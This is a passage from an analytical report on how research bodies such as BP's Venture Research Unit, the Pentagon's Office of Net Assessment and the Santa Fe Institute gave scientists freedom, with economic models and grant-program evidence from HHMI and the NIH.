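BP funded a purer experiment in giving researchers a free hand. From 1980 to 1990, its Venture Research Unit, under the physicist Donald Braben, spent £20 million on about 30 researchers and small teams in Europe and North America, according to RAND's *Venture Research*. That is an average of roughly £670,000 each. BP could easily afford the £2 million a year, since its annual profits in that decade often exceeded £1 billion.

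Braben believed that peer review of proposals stifles creativity. According to Hill's *Venture research and diversity*, the idea was that a funder should instead give able scientists resources and let them follow their curiosity with few or no constraints. Applicants wrote no more than a page, or telephoned. Braben and his colleagues thought that about one proposal in ten might transform its subject, and they invited those applicants to talk. They looked for people who questioned accepted ideas or had noticed an important gap in them. They held long conversations with applicants, both to test the science and to build trust.

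Braben has claimed many successes, including Ken Seddon's work on ionic liquids, which are salts that stay liquid at or near room temperature and can replace solvents that evaporate into the air. Another is research by Nigel Franks, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and others on how ants organise themselves without a leader. Ants leave a scent on the paths they take. Those on a shorter path finish the round trip sooner, so scent builds up faster there and attracts more ants. Computer scientists later used this principle to search for short routes through networks.

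By Braben's own count, about half the projects changed their fields. If he is right, that is a very high success rate, and it would support his claim in Times Higher Education that backing such scientists is low-risk as well as high-reward. But Braben both chose the scientists and decided which of them had succeeded. RAND based its summary of the scheme on his books, so it isn't an independent check. Nobody followed the applicants the unit turned down, some of whom may have done equally well with other money. The unit's results show that a funder can find serious scientists without long proposals, but not that half of such awards will succeed.

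BP closed the unit in 1990, when a new chairman was reorganising the company and cutting costs. University College London later created a smaller version, a fellowship, and Braben led the selection. When RAND described it, the university had made one award, which gave the biochemist Nick Lane three years of funding. Braben had shown that the method needed little administration, but it did need a rich organisation willing to trust one man's choices. He had great difficulty finding another after BP.

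### Andrew Marshall's office in the Pentagon

The Office of Net Assessment was the closest to RAND in subject and people. A net assessment compares the military strength of the United States with a rival's, including each side's habits and weaknesses, to judge where the balance is heading over decades. Andrew Marshall, who had worked at RAND and later studied its decline with Augier and March, became the office's first director in October 1973. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2012) argues from interviews with Marshall and papers from his RAND years that he had already formed most of his ideas about the work by then.

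Marshall stayed until January 2015, when he was 93. The office was tiny. *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025), a reprinted *New York Times* report, puts its cost at $10–20 million a year. In a 2025 essay on the website of CNAS, a Washington research organisation, Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked at the office, puts its research budget at roughly $20 million, a sum he says people in the Pentagon call "budget dust", and its staff at a dozen or so.

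Marshall picked the people and most of the questions himself, so his staff and outside contractors were less free than he was. He was independent because his superiors asked for little in particular and kept him in his post through eight presidencies. He bought many small studies from the contractors. *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025), by The Dupuy Institute, one of those contractors, lists the institute's work for him, including a 2003 report on Soviet and Russian influence on Chinese military thinking.

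Krepinevich credits the office with seeing China's military challenge decades early. He also describes its work on how heavily military spending weighed on the Soviet economy. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had thought the burden much lighter. It later raised its estimate to 16–18% of the country's output, though it had other reasons to do so, including new information about Soviet prices. Marshall also promoted the idea that accurate weapons, sensors and computers would transform warfare. Schutte quotes a Chinese general who called him "our great hero" and said that Chinese officers had translated all his writings. This is good evidence that Marshall was influential, but it doesn't show that his forecasts were right. Much of the office's work is secret, so outsiders can't easily count its mistakes.

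The office survived at least one earlier threat. In 2013, when the Defense Department was considering closing it, two Republican and two Democratic House members wrote to the Secretary of Defense that abolishing it would be "a serious error", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, then the Secretary of Defense, ordered the "disestablishment" of the Office of Net Assessment. His memo told officials to move its civilian staff to other jobs and cancel its contracts (Breaking Defense, 2025). It also gave his deputy 30 days to plan how to rebuild the office in line with Hegseth's priorities, and the official statement, reproduced in Small Wars Journal (2025), promised a rebuilt office too. According to the encyclopaedia article *Office of Net Assessment*, Hegseth later restored the office with a smaller budget. The article cites a *Washington Post* report of 24 October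 2025, whose headline described the office as both restored and downgraded. The closure was therefore temporary, but the office lost its staff, its contracts and at least seven months.

Critics thought the office deserved to be closed. Senator Charles Grassley had questioned its contracts for years and, as The Independent reported, had urged Hegseth to close it. Fox News (2025) reported that the office had produced no classified net assessments for years. That charge is serious if true, because such assessments were the office's main purpose. Yang (2025) argues in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* that the closure was at least partly political and that it turned the Pentagon towards short-term concerns. The office's later restoration doesn't settle the matter, since either a reformer or a political opponent might have brought back a smaller office under closer control.

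### The Santa Fe Institute

George Cowan, a chemist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, founded the Santa Fe Institute in 1984 with a group of mostly senior scientists, including the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. They thought universities kept the disciplines too far apart to study complex systems such as markets and immune systems, in which many interacting parts produce unplanned patterns.

The institute had no wealthy parent organisation, so Cowan and his colleagues raised money from many sources. John Reed, the head of the bank Citicorp, which had lost heavily on loans to developing countries, was dissatisfied with what economists could tell him and paid for a programme in economics. In 1987 Kenneth Arrow, whose voting theorem had begun with a question at RAND, helped to bring ten economists together with ten physicists, biologists and computer scientists to see what they could learn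 from each other. Since then, foundations, federal agencies, wealthy individuals and companies that pay a yearly membership fee have supported the institute. Its budget in 2011 was just over $10 million.

The institute keeps its costs low by employing few people. It has no departments and no tenure. A small resident faculty serves fixed terms, and about a hundred external members visit from posts at universities and other institutions. The scientists recruit their colleagues and choose their own questions, within the limits of what donors and agencies will fund. They publish openly, so outsiders can judge the results.

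The best-known result came thirteen years after the founding. Biologists had long known that large animals use less energy for their weight than small ones. If *B* is the energy that an animal uses per second and *M* is its mass, then roughly

*B* = *B*₀ × *M*^(3/4)

where *B*₀ is a constant. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another therefore needs only about 1,000 times as much energy. In 1997 Geoffrey West, a physicist, and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed an explanation. They assumed that blood vessels branch until they reach every part of the body, that the smallest vessels are the same size in all animals, and that evolution has kept the work of pumping as low as possible. The power of ¾ follows from these assumptions. Some biologists dispute the derivation, and others dispute whether ¾ fits the data. But the work needed a physicist and ecologists to collaborate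 for years on a question that no client had asked, which is what the founders had hoped for.

Santa Fe's critics include the journalist John Horgan, who argued in 1995 that complexity researchers had promised a general theory they were unlikely ever to find. Three decades later they still have no such theory, but they have produced many useful models of particular systems.

### What ended the freedom, and what preserved it

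| | Bell Labs | ARPA's computing office | Venture Research | Office of Net Assessment | Santa Fe Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who paid, and why they could** | Telephone subscribers, through a regulated monopoly | Taxpayers, through a defence agency with a broad mandate | BP, from large oil profits | The Pentagon, for which the cost was trivial | Donors, foundations, agencies and companies; costs are low |
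| **Who chose the people** | Research managers | The office's director | Braben and his colleagues | Mainly Marshall | The institute's scientists |
| **Who chose the questions** | Managers set broad problems; some researchers found their own | Directors set the aim; researchers chose most of the work | The researchers | Mainly Marshall | The researchers, within what they could fund |
| **How anyone judged the work** | Yearly review by managers | Visits and annual meetings | Conversation and trust | A few senior officials, mostly in secret | Journals, visitors and funders |
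| **What came out** | Transistor, information theory, Unix | ARPANET, shared computing, early AI | Ionic liquids, studies of ants; many successes by Braben's count | Early warnings about China; work on the Soviet economy | Models of markets, organisms and cities |
| **What ended or preserved it** | Break-up in 1984, then slow decline | Demands for military relevance from 1969 | Closure by BP in 1990 | Closure in March 2025; restored smaller that year | Many funders and a small payroll |

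Researchers at Bell Labs, ARPA and BP lost their freedom because their funders' circumstances changed. AT&T lost its monopoly, Congress told the Defense Department to justify its research, and BP got a new chairman. None of these funders first showed that undirected research had stopped producing good results. RAND also lost freedom when its main client's circumstances changed. The Office of Net Assessment was the only one of these bodies whose critics emphasised poor output, and even there politics may have mattered more.

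The loss of a protector ended these arrangements less consistently, because an arrangement can survive its founder as long as the funder still wants it. Braben's scheme hardly existed without him, but the Office of Net Assessment lasted ten years after Marshall retired, and ARPA's office kept its freedom through several changes of director in the 1960s.

Venture Research and the Office of Net Assessment stayed very small, but their funders still closed them. Growth, which Augier, March and Marshall blamed for much of RAND's decline, therefore explains little here. Being small may even have made the two bodies easier to close, because few people would lose their jobs and hardly anyone outside would notice.

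Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, offers a different explanation, based on the kind of institution that houses or funds a research body. He argues that governments' own institutes are politically fragile, that universities' internal politics threaten their centres, and that bodies funded by industry drift towards consensus. One of his examples is Oxford's closure of its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. The older cases fit his theory only partly. The Office of Net Assessment lasted more than fifty years inside a government department, longer than most independent institutes. BP supported scientists because they disagreed with the consensus, and the danger came from BP's changing priorities. Each of these funders could end the arrangement alone.

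Santa Fe is a good test of the claim that such freedom can't last. The institute is still independent after more than forty years, several presidents and the departure of its founders. West's work on organisms, and later on cities, came much later in its life than the decade or so in which Augier and colleagues think RAND was at its most original. The claim is therefore false if taken literally, and Bell Labs had already made it doubtful by running for almost sixty years before the break-up of AT&T.

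Having many funders seems to have protected Santa Fe, although Prasad and Schneider think that having many clients harmed RAND. Unlike most of RAND's later clients, many of Santa Fe's donors give to the institute as a whole, and no single donor can close it by leaving. But the institute has to keep raising money, and a subject that donors find dull may never get any.

Santa Fe is much weaker evidence that an organisation like RAND or Bell Labs could have stayed free. Theoretical work needs little besides salaries and computers, and universities pay most of the external members' salaries. Employing a hundred such people at $200,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost the institute $20 million a year, about twice its whole budget in 2011. People also notice Santa Fe because it survived, while many small institutes founded with similar aims have closed and left little trace.

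## When does it make economic sense to pay for research without directing it?

Some of the first economists to study research funding closely worked at RAND. In the late 1950s they explained why firms spend too little on basic research, and why a funder with a hard problem should often back several approaches at once. RAND depended on government research money, so they had an interest in the first conclusion, but readers can check their reasoning. Later economists studied how to pay people for work that will probably fail, and when a funder gains more from directing researchers than from letting them choose.

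### Why firms spend too little on basic research

Richard Nelson, who belonged to RAND's group on the economics of research, published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959. He argued that basic research often makes many later inventions possible, but that nobody can predict which. A firm that pays for the research will therefore miss much of the benefit. If a study cost 10 and were worth 5 to each of six industries, society would gain 20, but a firm that paid for it and sold in only one of those industries would lose 5.

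When Nelson wrote *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"* much later, he thought most of this argument had held up. The main exception was that people can patent some basic results, which helps the owner but may stop others from building on the work. The argument applies much less to invention in general, which his survey *The Economics of Invention* (1959) describes as strongly motivated by the prospect of profit.

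Kenneth Arrow wrote a more general account at RAND in 1959. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons why a market will produce too little research. First, research is risky, and nobody can fully insure it, because an inventor who is paid for failing has less reason to succeed. Second, inventors can't keep all the value of what they find. If someone discovers that a metal resists heat, the next person to test similar metals is using that discovery, but no workable patent law could require payment for that use. Third, knowledge costs almost nothing to use again. Ideally it would be free once it exists, but then nobody would earn anything by producing it.

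Arrow expected the shortage to be worst in basic research, whose results are mainly useful to other researchers. A large company can reduce the risk by running many small projects, as AT&T did at Bell Labs. But Arrow showed that a monopoly has a weaker incentive to invent, because a new product partly replaces profits it already earns. A monopoly whose invention raises its profits from 30 to 50 gains only 20, whereas an outside inventor who licensed the same invention to a competitive industry might earn the whole 50. AT&T had an advantage because it could use so many of its own discoveries.

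These arguments show that someone other than a profit-seeking firm should pay for basic research, but not that researchers should choose the questions. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) points out that the usual argument justifies a subsidy without explaining why the money should go to a university instead of a company. A government could pay for all the basic research in a country and still direct every detail of it.

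Arrow partly made the case for giving researchers freedom. He compared a research contract to hiring a professional, who sells his best judgement rather than a particular result. He also suggested more contracts with individuals, because he thought individual talent mattered much more than the firm. This is close to person-based funding, though Arrow offered no evidence about talent. He admitted that paying researchers' costs whatever they produce leads to some abuse, but thought the hope of another contract would limit this.

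### How many approaches should a funder pay for?

Arrow also argued that a funder should start with a wide variety of studies, because nobody knows much at first about which will work, and then drop the weaker ones as evidence comes in. He credited this idea to Burton Klein and William Meckling. Other economists at RAND, including Armen Alchian, shared it.

Suppose solving a problem is worth 100, and each line of research costs 2 and has a 10% chance of solving it. Ten independent lines have about a 65% chance of at least one success, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If ten researchers all follow the same line, which either works or doesn't, their chance is only 10%.

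If a funder already supports n lines, another one matters only if all of those fail, which happens with probability 0.9ⁿ. The next line is therefore worth paying for as long as

100 × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ > 2

The left side is 2.06 when n is 15 and 1.85 when n is 16, so the funder should support 16 lines. Together they cost 32 and have an 81% chance of success, which leaves an expected gain of 49.5.

Now suppose a director can identify one line with a 50% chance of success. If the funder supports only that line, the expected gain is 48, slightly less than from the 16 lines chosen without special knowledge. The best plan is to support the director's line and nine of the others, for an expected gain of 60.6. Even a very good director should therefore leave most of the other researchers at work.

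The answer changes when research is expensive.

| Cost of each line | Best plan without the director | Best plan with the director |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 lines, gain of 49.5 | The director's line and 9 others, gain of 60.6 |
| 5 | 7 lines, gain of 17.2 | The director's line alone, gain of 45 |
| 10 | No line is worth more than it costs | The director's line alone, gain of 40 |

When a line of research costs 2, the director's knowledge is worth about 11. When it costs 10, the knowledge is worth 40, and without that knowledge the funder has no reason to pay for any research. Undirected funding therefore makes much more sense for mathematicians who need only pencils and paper than for a team that needs a particle accelerator or a great deal of computing power.

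Charles Hitch described this problem in a comment on Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built rival prototypes at their own expense, and the Army Air Corps gave the winner a production contract. By about 1960 a new aircraft or missile cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, so the Air Force usually chose a design from drawings and paid one company to develop it. That company no longer had a rival to put pressure on it, so the Air Force had to supervise it closely. High costs can therefore lead a funder to direct the work even when it doesn't know which design is best, and Hitch thought the result was seriously inefficient.

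### Variety is not the same as freedom

The example supports trying different things, but a funder could get the same variety by assigning 16 people to 16 different lines of research. Letting researchers choose their own work is better only if they know of promising lines that the funder would miss, or can judge better than the funder when to abandon one.

Researchers who choose their own work may even produce less variety. Dasgupta and Maskin observe in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that many scientific problems and the possible approaches to them are public knowledge. If everyone can see that one line of research has a 12% chance of success and the rest have 10%, each researcher may sensibly pick the 12% line. Suppose the 16 researchers crowd into only four lines, each with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one line succeeds falls from 81% to 34%, and the expected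 gain falls from 49.5 to about 2.

A director could prevent this by making sure people worked on different lines of research, even without knowing which was best. A milder remedy is to tell researchers what the others are doing and give more credit to those who try something else.

The atomic bomb project shows that a firmly directed programme can also fund several approaches at once. According to Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), American officials at first backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production. Experts changed their minds several times between 1940 and 1943 about which was most promising, so a director who had picked one method at the beginning could easily have picked the wrong one. In December 1941, for example, experts thought the centrifuge was one of the two best methods, but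 less than a year later officials cancelled its production plant.

### Nelson's fighters and Klein's jet engines

Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) recommended parallel projects when the Air Force wanted a large advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. In 1961 he published a version of the argument with an example about a new fighter aircraft, which Scherer restates.

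Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40% chance of showing that the design is good. If it does, finishing the plane takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and finish the best. Nelson assumed that each month of delay was as bad as spending another $1 million.

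| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Two prototypes are cheaper and quicker than one, because the Air Force is then less likely to have to finish a bad design. If delay matters as much as Nelson assumed, three are better still.

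Scherer added the plan in the last row and criticised Nelson for leaving it out. Under this plan, the Air Force would test one prototype and build the next only if the first turned out badly. This is the cheapest plan but also the slowest. It does worse than three at once if a month's delay costs $1 million, but would be better than any other plan in the table if a month cost less than about $0.5 million. Scherer's objection is valid but limited. It means the case for parallel work depends a good deal on urgency, because a funder with plenty of time can often save money by trying one thing after another.

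In *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962), Klein used about fifty case studies of military projects to explain when early tests are worth paying for. He compared developing a fighter with building a bridge. Engineers know most of what they need before they start a bridge, so they can choose the best design and keep to it. Fighters almost never turned out as planned. Of six that Klein's group studied, four ended up with different engines, five needed extensive changes to the airframe, and three had quite different roles from the ones the Air Force intended. Only one kept both its planned technology and its planned role.

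Klein thought the crucial question was how much a developer could learn before spending most of the money. If the only way to find out whether a $100 million system works is to finish it, the developer might as well choose the design that looks best. But if spending $15–20 million would remove much of the doubt, it makes sense to test several designs and eliminate the bad ones. Jet engines were often like this. A preliminary model costing $5–15 million could reveal a good deal about an engine that might still have serious problems after $150 million had been spent on it.

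In nearly all the outstanding programmes Klein examined, the developer began with a very loose idea of the final system, tested rough versions early and tried several solutions to the hardest problems. Klein believed that fixing an exact goal at the start slowed progress, because engineers then had to work towards one particular combination of features when a better one might have been easier to achieve. This was a surprising view at RAND, where, according to Hounshell, others hoped to build a "science of warfare" that would optimise the whole Air Force.

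Klein had better evidence that early learning is cheap than that developers should keep their goals loose. In his data on 22 aircraft and missile systems, cost estimates generally became more accurate as development went on. He admitted he couldn't prove his claim about goals to a sceptic. His case studies were not a random sample, and developers who were already doing well may have found it easier to keep an open mind.

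### Manso on paying people to take risks

Researchers who are free to try something new may still avoid it if failure means losing their jobs. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, works out how to pay someone whose choices the employer can't observe. In his model, the person works for two periods and in each can shirk, use a familiar method with a known chance of success, or try a new one whose chance of success is unknown.

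Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new one has a 35% chance of being a method that always works, and otherwise it never works. Someone who uses the familiar method twice can expect one success. Someone who tries the new method first, keeps it if it works and goes back to the familiar one if it doesn't can expect

0.35 + 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.5) = 1.025 successes

The new method is worth trying even though it is less likely to succeed at first, because the researcher can use in the second period what he learned in the first. Over ten periods the advantage is much larger, with about 6.4 expected successes if he tries the new method and 5 if he doesn't.

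Now suppose the employer fires anyone who fails in the first period. The familiar method then gives 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 expected successes before the job ends, and the new one gives 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70. A researcher paid for each success would choose the familiar method, so the firing rule would lower performance even though it was meant to improve it.

Manso's best contract for encouraging new methods pays a bonus for success in the second period but not the first, because the familiar method is more likely to produce an early success. A researcher who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. For some very risky methods, the contract also pays for an early failure.

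This is because the employer has to infer from the results what the researcher probably did. In the example, two successes in a row are 1.4 times as likely with the new method as with the familiar one (35% versus 25%), while an early failure is 1.3 times as likely (65% versus 50%). Two successes are slightly better evidence that the researcher tried the new method, so the employer should reward those and needn't pay for failure. With a riskier method, an early failure might be the better evidence.

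Such a contract works only if the researcher believes the employer will keep to it. Manso finds that a series of short contracts costs more and sometimes can't encourage exploration at all, because the employer has promised nothing about later rewards. He gives academic tenure as an example of a long commitment. Researchers also need prompt feedback so that they can drop a method that isn't working. RAND's "murder boards" gave researchers this feedback without a manager telling them what to study.

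When the best method is already known, ordinary performance pay and the threat of dismissal work better. The threat can also help with new work if the main danger is that people will do nothing, but it does harm if the main danger is that they will stick to safe choices. Manso reports that Bank of America told a team testing new services to expect 30% of its experiments to fail. Despite this target, only 10% failed in the first year, because the team still feared that too many failures would make the rest of the bank reject it.

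Manso's model is a stronger argument for being patient with researchers than for letting them choose their own work. The employer still decides whether it wants a new method, and it could also choose the problem. Mervin Kelly did something similar at Bell Labs when he set up a group to study solids and waited for the transistor.

### What scientists will give up for control

Aghion and colleagues address more directly who should choose the research approach. In their model, a product needs several stages of research, all of which must succeed. Each stage has a practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, and another that contributes nothing to the product. Scientists find out which approach they would enjoy more only after they start, and they prefer the practical one with probability α.

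A scientist who is free to choose accepts a wage of R. A company can order everyone to take the practical approach, but it has to pay R + (1 − α)z, where z is the extra pay that makes up for doing disliked work. If completing the stage is worth V, the expected gain from one scientist is

- αpV − R, if the scientist is free
- pV − R − (1 − α)z, if the company gives orders

Direction is therefore worth paying for when the expected value of practical work (pV) is greater than the cost of making someone do it (z).

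It usually makes sense to give researchers freedom at the beginning of a project and direct them near the end. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages all succeed. At the last stage, wages hardly matter, and the company wants everyone working on the drug. After the first stage, there may be only a one in a thousand chance that the other nine will succeed, so completing the first stage is worth about $10 million. It may then be better to hire free scientists at $100,000 a year than directed ones at $200,000, even if some of the free scientists work on something else. In this model, it never makes sense to direct the early stages and leave the later ones free.

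In another of their examples, with eight stages, the best plan leaves the first three to free scientists and gives a 7.8% chance of a finished product. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because directed scientists cost more and the company hires too few of them. But the example assumes that free scientists cost nothing, so the funder can hire as many as it likes, which makes freedom look much better than it would be in practice.

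The saving on wages alone is probably too small to justify freedom. Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Scott Stern, who compared job offers made to the same young biologists and found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less. If a directed scientist costs 25% more than a free one, then in Aghion and colleagues' model freedom can be the better choice, at a stage still worth funding, only if free scientists would choose the practical approach more than 80% of the time (1 divided by 1.25). If directed scientists cost twice as much, as in the drug example, the threshold is 50%.

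Aghion and colleagues give good reasons to think wages understate the value of freedom. Some scientists would refuse a directed job at almost any salary, so they never appear in Stern's comparison. Companies also have to pay the people who give the orders. Most importantly, a scientist who pursues a different idea may start something valuable. A company may have two uses for an idea, one that is two stages from a product and another that is five. Even if the second is more valuable in the long run, the company may assign everyone to the first because directed scientists are too expensive for such distant work. Scientists who chose their own work would probably make some progress on both.

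A funder can raise α by choosing researchers who share its aims. When their aims differ, α is low and the funder gains less from giving them freedom. In the earlier example, if half of the 16 researchers choose lines of research that are of no use to the funder, the expected gain falls from 49.5 to about 25. RAND reduced this problem by attracting many people who already cared about the Air Force's work.

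Researchers will accept lower pay in exchange for freedom only if they expect to keep it. Aghion and colleagues argue that a company can't convincingly promise them lasting freedom, because it will want to take control as soon as the work becomes valuable. A university can make that promise because its administrators gain much less from directing researchers. RAND's broad contract gave its researchers similar protection from direction by the Air Force, but RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, could still direct them.

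RAND's work on missiles fit the model fairly closely. Bruno Augenstein was free to study intercontinental missiles while the answer was uncertain and the work was cheap, and companies with managers and deadlines later did the expensive engineering.

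## Does funding people instead of projects give better results when it is measured?

Most of the evidence comes from American biomedical research, where two large funders have long paid similar scientists in very different ways. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, mainly funds projects, while the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, funds people. The institute's scientists publish many more highly cited papers, but they also have more money and prestige, and the institute chooses them very carefully.

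### Howard Hughes investigators and ordinary grants

Most biomedical scientists at American universities depend on the NIH's standard project grant, the R01. In 2007 it paid an average of $225,000 a year in direct costs. The grant usually lasts three to five years, and the funding stops if the NIH does not renew it. Applicants describe their experiments in advance, and reviewers often want to see early results before they approve the rest.

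In the 1990s, scientists could become Howard Hughes investigators only if their universities nominated them. The institute typically appointed investigators for five years and let them change direction whenever they liked. To stay on, they submitted their five best recent papers and a short plan, and defended their work before a panel of eminent scientists. Those who failed still got two more years of funding. These terms were close to what Manso's theory recommends for risky work, and he helped test them.

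*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) followed 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. The institute was as patient as it claimed to be. It dropped 15.5% of them at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second, and a scientist's recent papers predicted the result of only the second review.

The economists compared the investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. The prizes were small, so the winners still needed NIH grants. Even before their appointment, the investigators had an average of 8.5 papers among the most cited 1% in the life sciences, against 3.7 for the prize winners. The economists therefore used earlier papers, NIH funding, sex, career age and type of laboratory to estimate each scientist's chance of being appointed. They gave a prize winner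 with chance *p* a weight proportional to *p* / (1 − *p*), so that someone with a 50% chance counted nine times as much as someone with a 10% chance. After dropping 49 people who had no close match, they compared how much each group's output had changed.

By this method, a Howard Hughes appointment increased a scientist's papers by 39%, papers in the top 5% by 55%, and papers in the top 1% by 97%. The size of the last effect is much less certain than its direction. The standard error implies a range of roughly 23% to 215%, and a simpler before-and-after comparison without the weights gives 44%.

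The two groups' output hardly differed for the first three years, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who evaluated the scheme after three years would have concluded that it had no effect.

The investigators also published 35% more "flops", papers cited less than anything they had written before. Azoulay and colleagues take this as evidence of greater risk-taking, since selecting talented people would not explain more failures. But the investigators wrote more papers of every kind. With similar weighting methods, their total output rose by about 25% and their flops by 31–37%, so most of the extra flops may reflect the extra papers.

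The subjects of the papers are better evidence of exploration. The investigators worked on newer topics, and the keywords on their papers overlapped about 10% less with those on their earlier work. A wider range of journals cited their papers. Freedom is a natural explanation, although a bigger laboratory can also cover more subjects.

### Money, prestige and selection

Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that Howard Hughes investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. They argue that papers per dollar is a poor measure of productivity if good ideas are scarce. This is a fair point, but a funder with a fixed budget still has to consider what else the money could have bought.

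Prestige probably explains only a little of the difference. In related research reported by The Scientist, Azoulay and other colleagues looked at papers scientists had published before their Howard Hughes appointments. Citations to some of them jumped after the appointments, although the papers had not changed. The jump was nearly twice as large for papers in less prominent journals, and younger scientists were more likely to benefit. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso describe the overall effect as very modest, so it can't account for a doubling of top papers. Prestige could matter more in a comparison of unknown researchers, some of whom have just won a famous fellowship.

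Selection is harder to rule out, because the weights correct only for things the economists could measure. The committee may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The investigators' output had also risen just before their appointments.

Project grants can also give researchers more freedom than their rules suggest. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammals. The NIH funded him anyway, and he put nearly all his effort into the third project, for which he shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. He believed that he would have lost his funding if it had failed. Howard Hughes funding may therefore differ from project grants more in its tolerance of failure than in the freedom it gives researchers to choose their work.

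### The NIH's own experiments

In 2004 the NIH began its own scheme for funding people, the Director's Pioneer Award. Applicants sent a five-page essay and three letters of reference but didn't have to submit a budget, and the NIH interviewed finalists. Winners received $500,000 a year for five years and had to start work substantially different from their earlier research. The award now pays $700,000 a year in direct costs, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

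The NIH asked the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI) to evaluate the first 35 Pioneer Awards, which had cost $87.5 million. *Evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award Program-DP1* (Anderson, 2013), a briefing by a senior NIH official, summarises the results. STPI compared the winners with 35 R01 holders in similar fields, at similar institutions and at the same career stage. It also recruited 94 experts, who rated each scientist's five best papers without seeing who had paid for them.

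The experts rated the Pioneers' work as clearly more important and more innovative. But the Pioneers had about twice as much money as the matched R01 holders and published the same number of papers per dollar. Judging scientists by their five best papers favours whoever has written more. If a Pioneer wrote 40 papers and an R01 holder 20, the experts would see the top eighth of the Pioneer's work and the top quarter of the R01 holder's, so the Pioneer would look better even if their average paper were no better.

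STPI also compared the Pioneers with 39 Howard Hughes investigators, who could work on anything and whose funding could be renewed. The experts found no statistically significant difference. The investigators published more, but not more per dollar. Anderson suggests that more money produced more impact, and that flexibility probably does not explain the differences between the two groups.

The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of the NIH that supports basic biology, has made a much larger change. Since 2016 its Maximizing Investigators' Research Award, or MIRA, has funded a laboratory's whole programme of research, generally for five years (NIGMS, *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) (R35)*). According to Randolph (2026), in *Highlights from NIGMS Strategic Plan Outcomes Presentation*, more than 70% of scientists with R01-sized grants from the institute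 had a MIRA by 2025.

FASEB, a federation of American biological societies, reports that MIRA holders publish more, are cited more and apply for fewer other NIH grants than matched R01 holders. The time saved on applications is a benefit, but the comparison of output is less convincing because, in its first two years, MIRA accepted established scientists only if they already had two R01s or one very large one. The typical MIRA award is also bigger than the typical R01, at $250,000 a year against $200,000, according to NIGMS (2022).

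The NIGMS figures also show that established scientists renewed 94% of their MIRAs but only 48% of their R01s. The high renewal rate gives scientists a lot of security, but it isn't evidence of better research, because NIGMS created the MIRA scheme and also decides on renewals, and a funder that renews almost everyone rarely stops weak work.

Some scientists accepted less money in exchange for this security. Genes to Genomes, a genetics society's blog, described researchers whose funding fell by a reported average of 12% when they accepted a MIRA in place of their earlier grants. Some expected to lay off staff.

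### Would researchers rather have more time?

The Howard Hughes institute later extended its appointments from five years to seven, arguing that stable support lets researchers take more risk. Myers and Tham (2023) cite this change in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* and test the reasoning behind it. They asked professors at 150 American institutions how imaginary grants would change their research. Every grant could pay for any project, but the amount and length varied at random so that the effects of money and time could be separated.

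Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on professors without tenure. Larger grants made researchers more likely to expand their existing work than to explore something unrelated. A realistic change of 15–30% in a grant's size or length altered the chance that a researcher would choose a particular strategy by only one or two percentage points.

Myers and Tham also estimated how much money people would give up for more time. If *A* is the total amount and *D* the number of years, the value of a grant was roughly proportional to

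*A*^0.8 × *D*^0.2

On average, researchers would give up only about $45,000 of a five-year, $1 million grant to get a sixth year. This makes sense if they expect to win other grants, since an extra year without extra money does not pay salaries.

The survey is good evidence that a funder will achieve little by spreading the same sum over another year or two. It is weaker evidence about a scheme like Howard Hughes, where scientists can expect to stay for a decade or more. People may also be bad at predicting what they would do with a grant they have never had. But Myers and Tham's main conclusion is that the design of a grant may matter more because it attracts different people than because it changes what people do, which is important for anyone who copies the scheme.

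None of the comparisons of real grants isolates freedom.

| Comparison | More freedom? | More time? | More money? | Similar people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard Hughes investigators and prize winners | Yes | Yes | Yes | On measured traits, after weighting |
| Pioneers and matched R01 holders | Yes | Often | About twice as much | Matched by field, institution and career stage |
| MIRA and R01 holders | Yes | Often | Usually | Matched, but early MIRA holders already had unusually large grants |
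| Myers and Tham's imaginary grants | No, all were free | Varied at random | Varied at random | Yes |

### One large grant or several small ones?

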